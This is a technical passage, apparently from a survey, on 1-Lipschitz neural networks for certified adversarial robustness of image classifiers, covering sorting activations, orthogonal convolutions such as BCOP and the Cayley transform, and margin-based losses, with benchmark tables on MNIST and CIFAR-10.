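FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group. MaxMin can in principle represent the same functions, because several MaxMin layers can carry out a full sort, but it needs more depth. FullSort is often harder to train. With orthogonal weights on MNIST, its error was 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MaxMin and 1.54% for ReLU.

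The paper also contains an early comparison of Lipschitz networks with adversarial training. Anil and colleagues constrained the weights for the ℓ∞ norm and trained with a hinge loss, which penalises every margin below a chosen target. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST for fully connected networks with three hidden layers, where ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

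| Training | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, ReLU, target for 0.3 | 83.1 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Lipschitz, MaxMin, target for 0.1 | 98.1 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Lipschitz, MaxMin, target for 0.3 | 94.7 | 75.6 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 99.0 | 82.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.15 | 98.6 | 84.9 | 0.3 |

MaxMin clearly improves on ReLU. Adversarial training gave better results at a perturbation size of 0.1, and the Lipschitz network did better at 0.3. The comparison at 0.3 puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because those networks had been trained only on smaller perturbations and, as Anil and colleagues noted, adversarial training needs larger networks. The network with the 0.3 target was also hard to attack with PGD, which needed 200 iterations, a different loss and a smaller random start, so a stronger attack might lower the 22.3% further.

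Anil and colleagues also plotted certified accuracies for these networks, but they print the wrong condition, requiring a margin above K·ε/2 for a network with Lipschitz constant K. In the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by K·ε independently, so the margin must exceed 2·K·ε. The general formula of Li and colleagues gives the same bound. The printed condition would make the certified radii four times too large.

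### What GroupSort networks can approximate

Classical theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, but their constructions use large weights that break a Lipschitz constraint. To get a version for 1-Lipschitz functions, Anil and colleagues adapted the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on when a family of simple functions can approximate all continuous ones.

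Their lemma concerns a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set. Two conditions are enough for the family to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function:

- For any two functions f and g in the family, it also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g). Mathematicians call such a family a lattice.
- For any two distinct points x and y, and any values a and b that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some function in the family equals a at x and b at y.

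To see why, take a target function g and a tolerance ε, and fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a function from the family that agrees with g at both x and y. By continuity, this function stays below g + ε near y. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set, so the minimum of the corresponding functions is below g + ε everywhere. This minimum still equals g at x, so it is above g − ε near x. Repeating this for enough points x for these neighbourhoods to cover the set, and taking the maximum of the resulting functions, gives a function within ε of g everywhere.

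GroupSort networks can satisfy both conditions. A single linear layer can fit any two permitted values. Running two networks side by side, applying MaxMin to their outputs and keeping the larger result gives their maximum. The combined network's first weight matrix stacks the two original ones vertically, and its later weight matrices are block-diagonal.

The combined network still obeys the constraint because the proof measures weight matrices by the ∞-norm, the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Stacking two matrices leaves each row unchanged, so this norm stays at 1. Stacking could break a constraint on the spectral norm, since two identical rows of length 1 form a matrix with spectral norm √2. The theorem holds when distances between inputs are measured in ℓ2 or any other ℓp norm, but all the weight matrices after the first must satisfy the ∞-norm constraint.

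The theorem therefore does not cover the orthogonal networks that the field uses for ℓ2 certificates. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they say in their conclusion that networks with orthonormal weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also notes the difference in norms.

*Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (2023) proved that GroupSort networks with spectral-norm constraints are universal if the last layer may amplify its input by √2. That factor would increase the Lipschitz bound and reduce the certified radius for a given margin. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) showed that, under the spectral norm, networks with trainable piecewise linear activations are at least as expressive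 as GroupSort networks, but did not establish whether they are universal. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), MaxMin networks whose depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs are not universal.

### Building an orthogonal convolution

Fully connected networks do poorly on photographs, so the design needed convolutions that preserve gradients. The reshaped kernel of Parseval networks does not give an orthogonal convolution, even when its rows are exactly orthonormal.

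A convolution may not be orthogonal even if its kernel, written as a matrix, has orthonormal rows. For example, on a one-dimensional signal with one channel, the kernel (0.71, 0.71) is a single row of norm 1, so it is already orthonormal. The convolution turns the signal 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1.41 at every position and 1, −1, 1, −1 into zero everywhere, so its singular values range from 0 to √2. Dividing the kernel by √2 lowers the largest singular value to 1, but the convolution still maps the alternating signal to zero.

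With several channels, the two entries of the kernel are matrices A and B. The rows of the reshaped kernel [A B] are orthonormal when AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An orthogonal convolution also requires ABᵀ = 0, which makes copies of the kernel at neighbouring positions perpendicular.

Li and colleagues satisfied both equations with projectors. A projector P keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and deletes the rest, so P = P² = Pᵀ, and I − P keeps what P deletes. The kernel [P, I − P] is orthogonal because P + (I − P) = I and P(I − P) = 0. Suppose a signal has two channels and three positions with the values (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and P keeps channel one. The convolution takes channel one from each position and channel two from the next, wrapping around at the end, which gives (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 4). The output contains the same six numbers, so its norm is unchanged. A general projector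 shifts a mixture of channels instead of a single one.

A kernel of width two is too small for most purposes, but applying one orthogonal convolution after another gives a larger orthogonal convolution. Block convolution computes the combined kernel by multiplying the entries as if they were the coefficients of polynomials:

[X₁, X₂] □ [Y₁, Y₂] = [X₁Y₁, X₁Y₂ + X₂Y₁, X₂Y₂].

Kautsky and Turcajová had shown in 1994 that every one-dimensional orthogonal convolution is a product of such pieces and one orthogonal matrix. Xiao and colleagues extended the construction to images in 2018 by alternating vertical and horizontal pieces. Li and colleagues turned it into a trainable layer, the Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization, or BCOP. For n channels and a K-by-K kernel, it works as follows:

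1. Training adjusts one free n-by-n matrix and 2(K − 1) free matrices with n rows and n/2 columns.
2. The Björck–Bowie iteration turns the square matrix into an orthogonal matrix H, and each of the others into a matrix R with orthonormal columns.
3. Each R gives a projector P = RRᵀ, which keeps half the dimensions.
4. Block convolution combines H with the K − 1 vertical and K − 1 horizontal pieces into one ordinary kernel, which a standard convolution routine then applies.

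Every step is differentiable, so a standard optimiser can train the free matrices. For 64 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel, these matrices contain 12,288 numbers, a third of the 36,864 weights in the finished kernel.

The rest of the network also had to preserve the gradient. Li and colleagues proved that a convolution that pads the image with zeros can be orthogonal only if its kernel has size 1, so they wrapped the image around at the edges. To reduce resolution, they moved neighbouring pixels into separate channels instead of skipping positions. They also left out batch normalization and residual connections. Averaging x and f(x), as Parseval networks do, keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 but shrinks the gradient whenever the gradients of the two terms point in different directions. A residual block that never shrinks the gradient can only add a constant to its input.

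### Separate regions in the space of orthogonal convolutions

A single-channel kernel of width two has only four orthogonal settings: (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. No continuous path of orthogonal kernels connects them, because the kernels in between, such as (0.5, 0.5), are not orthogonal. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so a layer that starts at (1, 0) and must remain orthogonal can never reach (0, 1).

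The number of disconnected regions grows with the number of channels, n. A projector's rank, the number of dimensions it keeps, is a whole number between 0 and n, so it cannot change gradually. Li and colleagues proved that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions of width K form 2(K − 1)n + 2 disconnected regions, and that those with 2-by-2 kernels for images form at least 2(n + 1)². With 64 channels, the 2-by-2 kernels form at least 8,450 regions, and training can explore only the region it starts in.

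Their remedy is to double the number of channels. Suppose a projector on n channels has rank k. Adding n channels and extending the projector to act on them with rank n − k brings its total rank to n, which is half of 2n, whatever k was. The original channels behave as before, and the network ignores the added ones. With twice the channels, projectors of exactly half rank can therefore reproduce any convolution of this type on the original channels, which is why BCOP fixes all its projectors at half rank. However, doubling the channels takes four times as many parameters.

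Even then, BCOP covers only some of the orthogonal convolutions for images. Li and colleagues constructed a 2-by-2 kernel that a single BCOP layer cannot represent, though two in succession can. The kernel differs from BCOP's only in applying the horizontal piece before the vertical one. It remained open whether reordering the pieces would produce every orthogonal convolution.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

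Li and colleagues compared BCOP with other ways of limiting a convolution's constant to 1:

- One-sided spectral normalization (OSSN) applies spectral normalization to the whole convolution instead of the reshaped kernel.
- Reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO) treats convolutions as Parseval networks do, but with exact orthogonality in place of the penalty.
- RK-L2NE divides the reshaped kernel by a cheap upper bound on its spectral norm, then by the kernel width.
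- Singular value clipping and masking (SVCM) lowers every singular value above 1 to 1, repeating the step until the constraint is tight.

The small network has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. Both use MaxMin and were trained with a hinge loss. On CIFAR-10, the target margin of 0.71 corresponds to a radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius of 36/255 (0.141) used to test certified robust accuracy (CRA). On MNIST, the target radius was 1.5 and the test radius 1.58. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the percentage CRA.

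| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | MNIST, small | MNIST, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK-L2NE | 58.82 / 44.65 | 56.75 / 43.40 | 95.85 / 39.77 | 96.76 / 37.79 |
| OSSN | 62.18 / 48.03 | 67.51 / 53.64 | 96.86 / 42.95 | 98.31 / 53.77 |
| BCOP | 64.53 / 50.01 | 72.16 / 58.26 | 97.54 / 45.84 | 98.69 / 56.37 |

BCOP also beat RKO and SVCM in every setting. The larger network raised BCOP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points but lowered RK-L2NE's, as one would expect if a loose bound makes each additional layer shrink the signal. Training the convolutions contributed to BCOP's accuracy, since the large network's certified accuracy fell to 27.47% when Li and colleagues froze the convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the final layers.

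After training, many singular values in the OSSN and RKO layers were close to zero, while BCOP's are all 1 by construction. Li and colleagues illustrate how rescaling can cause this with a diagonal matrix whose entries are a and b. The largest value of 2a + b with neither entry above 1 is at a = b = 1. But each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and rescaling then divides both by the larger entry, so they settle at a = 1 and b = 0.5. Li and colleagues included this division in the gradient calculation for their OSSN networks, which worked better, but the small singular values still appeared.

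The next table compares the large BCOP network with other provable defences on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks to minimise a computed bound on the worst-case loss. Qian and Wegman built a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class.

| Network | Unaltered | Certified | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, large | 72.16 | 58.26 | 64.12 |
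| Fully connected, MaxMin | 62.60 | 49.97 | 50.05 |
| Wong and colleagues, large | 59.76 | 50.60 | not given |
| Wong and colleagues, residual | 61.20 | 51.96 | not given |
| Qian and Wegman | 79.15 | 44.46 | 72.07 |

BCOP had the highest certified accuracy, over six points above the best network of Wong and colleagues. A published copy of Wong and colleagues' large network had 60.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.53% under PGD. The fully connected network's certificate was almost exact, with lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy less than a tenth of a point apart. The certificate was looser for the same design on MNIST at the much larger radius of 1.58, where certified accuracy was 54.46% and accuracy under PGD was 81.96%.

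These figures do not show that BCOP is more robust than Qian and Wegman's network. The true robust accuracy of their network is between 44.46% and 72.07%, which includes BCOP's entire range. With a separate network for each class, the scores can move independently, so the divisor in the certified radius is 2 instead of √2. Qian and Wegman had designed their network to withstand attacks, not to give certificates. Li and colleagues limited their claim to deterministic guarantees because randomized smoothing already certified much higher accuracies with high probability.

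BCOP's 72% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was also far below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks reached, although those networks were larger and used residual connections.

### Wasserstein estimates and computing cost

Classification accuracy depends on more than gradient attenuation, so Li and colleagues also repeated the Wasserstein test with convolutional networks. They estimated the distance between STL-10, a set of colour photographs, and images from a generative adversarial network trained on it. Each estimate is a lower bound, so higher is better.

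| Activation | OSSN | RKO | BCOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7.06 | 7.82 | 8.28 |
| MaxMin | 7.39 | 8.95 | 9.91 |

MaxMin improved the results with every kind of convolution, by only 0.33 with OSSN but by 1.63 with BCOP. An activation that preserves the gradient helps less when the linear layers still shrink it. Anil and colleagues had found the same with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images, where replacing spectral normalization with orthogonal weights raised the estimate by 0.27 with ReLU and 0.46 with MaxMin.

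Orthogonality made training slower. One training step of the large network on CIFAR-10 took 0.138 seconds with BCOP, 0.113 with OSSN and 0.041 with ordinary convolutions. BCOP's extra computation does not depend on image size, whereas that of OSSN and SVCM grows with the number of pixels. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), which proposed a different construction, objected that BCOP has to keep 2K − 1 matrices orthogonal for every kernel and gives no bound on how much errors in the projectors affect the finished kernel.

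BCOP is still used in a revised form. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) generalised it to convolutions that skip positions, spread out their kernels or process channels in separate groups. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they report that the revised version takes at most 1.13 times as long to run as a plain convolution.

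## Losses that make 1-Lipschitz networks robust, 2021–2022

A network can satisfy the Lipschitz constraint exactly and still have tiny certified radii, since scaling down the scores of a fragile network is enough to satisfy it. The constraint only limits how fast the scores can change, so the distance between the training images and the decision boundary depends on the loss.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to memorise CIFAR-100 images with random labels, once with cross-entropy on strongly magnified scores and once with a loss designed for such networks. Both versions classified over 99% of the training images correctly. With cross-entropy, 38% of the images had a certified radius of at least 36/255, compared with 91% with the other loss. At 72/255, the figures were 2% and 19%.

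### Classification as optimal transport

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) introduced the other loss in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*. They based it on the Wasserstein distance between the two classes of a binary problem. Anil and colleagues had earlier used the Wasserstein distance to measure gradient attenuation.

The distance has a second definition, in terms of moving mass. A transport plan specifies how much mass to move from each point x of the positive class to each point z of the negative class, so that one distribution turns into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

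W(P₊, P₋) = min over plans of E[ ‖x − z‖ ].

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, this minimum equals the largest value of E₊[f] − E₋[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f. The values of f at x and z differ by at most ‖x − z‖, so the difference between the class means cannot exceed the average distance between paired points in any plan. The harder part of the proof shows that the largest difference equals the smallest average distance.

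For that f, the inequality must be an equality for almost every pair (x, z) that the plan connects, so f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖. This means f falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way along the straight line from x to z. Where the gradient exists on that line, it has length 1 and points away from z.

A 1-Lipschitz network f can be trained to maximise the difference between its mean outputs on two classes, as the critic in a Wasserstein generative adversarial network is. Adding a constant to f does not change this difference, so Serrurier and colleagues shifted f to put zero halfway between the two means and classified inputs by the sign of f.

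The resulting classifier is poor even on easy problems. In a test with two interleaved crescents of points, the scores of the two classes overlapped although the crescents did not touch. The objective depends only on the average score of each class, so large scores on some points can offset wrong signs on others.

Béthune and colleagues proved that the error of the best critic can come arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes do not overlap. Their example places negative points at 0, 4, 8, … on a line and positive points at 3, 7, 11, …. The optimal transport plan pairs each positive point with the negative point three units to its left, so the critic f must rise by 3 between them. It can then fall by at most 1 before the next negative point. At best, f takes the values 0, 2, 4, … on the negative points and 3, 5, 7, … on the positive ones, so no threshold separates the classes.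 With 20 points in each class, the best threshold classifies 22 of the 40 correctly (Béthune and colleagues count 21).

A zigzag function that alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 is also 1-Lipschitz and classifies all 40 points correctly. But the difference between its class means is only 1, compared with 3 for the critic, so the critic scores better on the Wasserstein objective.

### The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss

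Serrurier and colleagues added a hinge term to penalise such errors:

loss(f) = E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ · E[ max(0, m − y·f(x)) ].

Here y is +1 or −1, m is the target margin and λ is the weight of the hinge term. The first two terms push the class means apart, and the hinge term penalises every image whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least m. In the example with 40 points and m = 0.5, the zigzag has a loss of −1 and the critic has a loss of at least −3 + 4.5λ, so the zigzag has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.44.

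The hinge loss that Li and colleagues used has no gradient for an image beyond the target margin m, so training stops improving that image's certificate. The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (hinge-KR) loss still decreases as the image's margin grows past m, but more slowly than before m. With equally common classes and λ = 50, the value used in the experiments, the gradient for an image inside the margin is 26 times that for an image beyond it. Raising m until no image lies beyond it would bring back the weak critic, because all images would again count equally.

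The paper proves four main results about the loss:

- A 1-Lipschitz function that minimises it exists for every λ above zero.
- Minimising it is still the dual of a transport problem. The new plan can count an image more than once, up to a limit set by λ, and this pays off for pairs of opposite classes less than 2m apart. The plan therefore gives extra weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate.
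- If the optimal plan has a density, some minimiser has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the data.
- If the classes are equally common and more than 2m apart, every minimiser has zero hinge loss and makes no errors.

An attacker who starts from an image x with a positive score and moves against the gradient travels along the line towards the image's partner in the transport plan, which belongs to the other class. Because the gradient has norm 1, the score falls by 1 for every unit of distance, so the attack reaches the boundary after a distance of f(x), which is also the certified radius. A trained network only approximates the optimum, and Serrurier and colleagues relied on experiments to support the claim that real attacks follow this direction. The attacked images may also help explain predictions, as discussed later with input gradients.

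For more than two classes, they trained one 1-Lipschitz score per class to separate that class from all the others. Because each score can change independently, the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores. Béthune and colleagues later replaced the separate scores in the loss with the margin R between the correct class's score and the highest other score, so the loss became −R + λ·max(0, m − R). They found that this version trained faster and produced higher robust accuracy.

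### A comparison with adversarial training

Serrurier and colleagues compared hinge-KR with adversarial training and with other losses on 1-Lipschitz networks. The networks for each dataset had the same layout but different weight constraints, activations and losses. The three Lipschitz networks in the table below all used orthogonalised weights and sorting activations, and differed only in their losses. The task was to detect eyeglasses in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy, with attacks of ℓ2 length 2 and 5 on 500 test images.

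| Attack | Adversarial training | Lipschitz, hinge | Lipschitz, cross-entropy | Lipschitz, hinge-KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04 | 97.20 | 94.51 | 96.07 |
| One-step, 2 | 90.52 | 86.79 | 81.40 | 87.44 |
| One-step, 5 | 82.96 | 37.70 | 43.90 | 64.01 |
| PGD, 2 | 81.98 | 88.65 | 84.17 | 88.75 |
| PGD, 5 | 61.35 | 34.90 | 48.02 | 69.79 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 2 | 32.14 | 80.80 | 79.02 | 88.62 |
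| Carlini–Wagner, 5 | 13.17 | 29.46 | 32.81 | 56.44 |

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack of length 5, networks trained with the hinge-KR loss kept 24 points more accuracy than those trained with cross-entropy and 27 more than those trained with the plain hinge loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, hinge-KR also led under DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves the input towards it.

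The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable. The adversarially trained network had the highest accuracy on unaltered images and against the one-step attack, but its accuracy collapsed under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper's list of training settings gives no perturbation size for this network, so the tested perturbations may have been much larger than those it trained on. The PGD attack was also weak. It takes several steps, so it should do at least as much damage as the one-step attack, but with perturbations of length 5 it left the hinge-KR network with 69.79% accuracy, compared with 64.01% after the one-step attack.

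All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The convolutions also did not have a strict Lipschitz bound. Serrurier and colleagues divided each convolution by a factor based on the average number of patches that contain a pixel, instead of the maximum. For a 3-by-3 kernel on an 8-by-8 grid, this factor is 2.75 instead of 3, so the layer's Lipschitz constant could exceed 1 by up to 9%.

### Temperature

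Cross-entropy can also produce large margins if its temperature suits the network. For two classes, cross-entropy with temperature t is

loss = log( 1 + exp(−y·f(x)/t) ).

Béthune and colleagues write the formula with a factor τ = 1/t, so a low temperature in their paper is a high one here.

In an unconstrained network, the temperature makes little difference to what the network can learn. Halving t has the same effect on the loss as doubling the weights of the last layer, which training can do without any change in t. Cross-entropy pushes the weights up without limit. The loss on two images with different labels approaches zero only if one score goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. Since the distance between the images is fixed, the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity too. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, its largest spectral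 norm grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed around 99%.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores in this way. If two images of opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart, their scores can be at most 0.5 and −0.5. At t = 1 the loss on each is 0.47, even though both are correctly classified with the largest possible margin. At t = 1/64 the loss is practically zero. Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for inaccuracy partly because of the default of t = 1.

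At high temperatures, the loss is close to log 2 − y·f(x)/(2t), which is linear in the score. Every image then has nearly the same influence on training, and the network behaves like the Wasserstein critic, with large average margins and many errors. At low temperatures, the gradient is large only for images that are misclassified or very close to the boundary, so training mainly improves accuracy and does little to widen the margins of images that are already correct.

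Béthune and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, with colour values from 0 to 1. Each pair gives certified robust accuracy (CRA), then accuracy under a PGD attack of the same ℓ2 length, both in per cent.

| t | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 / 52.5 | 10.0 / 46.2 | 2.0 / 38.8 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 / 56.8 | 25.5 / 50.2 | 13.1 / 44.3 |
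| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 / 53.5 | 33.0 / 49.6 | 23.1 / 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 / 48.2 | 36.2 / 43.6 | 29.3 / 40.4 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 / 43.4 | 34.8 / 40.0 | 30.4 / 36.9 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 / 39.5 | 33.5 / 37.3 | 29.7 / 35.1 |

The temperature t that gives the highest CRA rises with the radius, from 1/2 at 36/255 to 2 at 108/255. Lowering t from 1 to 1/8 adds 12 points of accuracy on unaltered images and reduces the CRA at 108/255 from 29.3% to 2.0%, but accuracy under PGD attack at that radius falls by less than two points. Although PGD can miss adversarial examples, a low temperature seems mainly to loosen the certificates, without making the network much easier to fool.

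The scale of the input matters as much as the temperature. Using colour values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes distances between images 255 times as large, which has the same effect as dividing t by 255. Plain cross-entropy can therefore give low accuracy with fairly tight certificates on one scale and high accuracy with tiny certificates on the other. In a separate experiment with values up to 256, Béthune and colleagues tuned a network of only 0.4 million parameters for accuracy and reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

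Béthune and colleagues also varied the temperature during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Two networks that started at temperatures of 1 and 1/4 and both finished at 1/2 reached almost the same accuracy and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature seemed to determine the balance between accuracy and robustness, regardless of the starting temperature. Because each method can produce a range of such balances, they recommend comparing two methods by their full accuracy-robustness curves instead of by one trained network from each.

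### Temperature with an offset

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, combined the temperature with an explicit demand for margin. Their loss subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t:

loss = t · cross-entropy( (F(x) − u·e_y) / t ).

The vector e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The offset resembles the one in Lipschitz-margin training, which raises the scores of the wrong classes instead. Here the Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, and the offset can also be fixed.

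With two classes, the loss falls at a rate of 1 / (1 + exp((M − u)/t)) as the margin M grows. This rate measures how much weight training gives to widening an image's margin. The table compares an image with margin 0.2 (certified radius 0.14) to one with margin 1 (certified radius 0.71).

| Offset u | Temperature t | Rate at margin 0.2 | Rate at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
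| 0 | 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| √2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| √2 | 1/4 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The rate is exactly 1/2 when the margin equals the offset u, so the offset determines where the incentive to widen the margin starts to fade, and the temperature determines how abruptly it fades. Without an offset, lowering the temperature to 1/4 almost removes the incentive to widen a margin of 1. With an offset of √2, the same change strengthens the incentive, because a margin of 1 is still below the offset.

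Prach and Lampert chose u = √2 because a margin of √2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1. They chose t = 1/4 to keep the gradient close to 1 for every image with a margin below 1/2. In a test on CIFAR-10, they multiplied both parameters by the same factor:

| u | t | Unaltered | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 | CRA, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
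| √2/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| √2 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4√2 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16√2 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off. The largest parameters do not give the most robust network at any radius, because a network trained with them makes too many errors to benefit from its wide margins. u and t change together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

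The loss can easily distort a comparison between layers. At 108/255, Prach and Lampert's largest network had a CRA of 49.0%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier result in their table, a network with skew orthogonal convolutions. The earlier network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 76.4%, and had a CRA of 63.0% at 36/255. Prach and Lampert's small network, in the second row of the table above, has results close to the earlier network's at every radius. Much of the apparent 13-point advantage may therefore come from the loss and not from the new layers.

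### An extra class for uncertified images

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, included the certificate in the classifier's output. Their networks, called GloRo networks, have an additional class that means "not certified". Its score is

F_extra = max over j of F_j + √2·L·ε,

where j runs over all the classes except the predicted one, L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and ε is the radius to certify. The predicted class keeps the highest score only if its lead over every rival exceeds √2·L·ε, which is the condition for a certified radius above ε. Otherwise the extra class wins.

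Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one. The label is always the true class, so any probability assigned to "not certified" increases the loss. In the earlier Lipschitz-margin example, with scores of 5 and 3 and L = 10, a GloRo network would give the correct class a probability of 59% for ε = 0.1 and 29% for ε = 0.2. As in Lipschitz-margin training, the network can be trained to raise this probability by widening the margin or lowering L.

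A GloRo network's Lipschitz constant can change during training, unlike that of the networks of Li and colleagues. Doubling all the scores leaves the certified radius unchanged but enlarges the differences that enter the cross-entropy. Training can therefore in effect set the temperature, while ε acts as the offset. For a 1-Lipschitz network, ε = 1 would add √2 to the highest incorrect score, the same amount that Prach and Lampert subtract from the correct one.

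The certificate is valid only if L is a true upper bound. Prach and Lampert point out that GloRo computes L from numerical estimates of each layer's largest singular value, which give a formal guarantee only if the iteration runs to convergence. Stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

Prach and Lampert's comparison lists a GloRo network with 77.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a CRA of 58.4% at 36/255. The large BCOP network has almost the same CRA, 58.3%, but only 72.2% accuracy on unaltered images. So a network without orthogonal layers could match the CRA of one built from them when its loss included the certification condition. GloRo also certified quickly, taking 0.4 seconds in a timing test by Leino and colleagues on networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. A method by Kolter and Wong that bounds the worst-case loss took 2,515.6 seconds.

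## Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal convolution layers, 2021–2022

BCOP keeps a convolution orthogonal by computing its kernel from matrices that training can change freely. Four more layers used this idea in 2021 and 2022, each with its own formula. Three are orthogonal apart from small errors. The fourth guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but is much simpler to compute.

Brau and colleagues describe all such layers in the same way. The optimiser adjusts a free parameter θ, which can be any matrix or kernel, and a fixed differentiable map Φ turns it into the weight W = Φ(θ) that the layer applies. The designer chooses Φ to make the layer 1-Lipschitz for every θ, so training can backpropagate through Φ and take ordinary gradient steps on θ without breaking the constraint. In a Parseval network, by contrast, the optimiser changes W itself, and a second step partly corrects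 the resulting departure from the constraint.

During training, the program has to recompute W = Φ(θ) after every update. After training, θ is fixed, so the program can compute W once and store it. The layer's inference speed then depends on the form of W.

### One small matrix per frequency

Mathematicians have long known formulas that produce orthogonal matrices, but a convolution with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, written as a matrix, has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. If the convolution wraps around at the edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 separate 64-by-64 matrices.

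To see why, take a one-dimensional signal that is a pure wave, with the value e^(iωp) at position p. Shifting it by one position multiplies every value by the same number, e^(iω). A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, weighted by the kernel, so its output is the same wave multiplied by one number. With c channels, the wave has one amplitude per channel, and the kernel has a c-by-c matrix W_s for each shift s. The convolution then multiplies the vector of amplitudes by

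Ŵ_ω = Σ_s W_s · e^(iωs).

A convolution that wraps around at the borders does not mix waves of different frequencies. This does not hold with zero padding, because a shifted wave is then no longer a multiple of the original.

The kernel (0.71, 0.71), the earlier example of a non-orthogonal convolution, has one channel, so each of its matrices is a single number. For signals with four positions, the absolute values of these numbers are 1.41, 1, 0 and 1, where 1.41 corresponds to the constant signal and 0 to the alternating one.

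A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves length, so for an input x and output y,

‖y‖² = Σ_ω ‖Ŵ_ω x̂_ω‖² ≤ (max_ω ‖Ŵ_ω‖)² · ‖x‖².

An input that contains only the worst frequency and its mirror image reaches this bound, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the largest spectral norm among the small matrices. By the same argument, the layer is orthogonal exactly when each small matrix is unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal. A formula that makes a matrix orthogonal can therefore make a whole convolution orthogonal if it is applied at every frequency.

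### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used a formula that Arthur Cayley published in 1846. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning one with Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B provides one through A = B − Bᵀ. The transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary and adding 1 to an imaginary number never gives zero. Transposing Q reverses the sign of A, so Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). All the factors in QᵀQ commute because they are built from the same matrix A, so they cancel and QᵀQ = I.

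For example, let B have the rows (3, 0.5) and (0, 7). Then:

- A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
- I + A has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and its inverse has the rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
- I − A has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
- Q, the product of I − A and the inverse, has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

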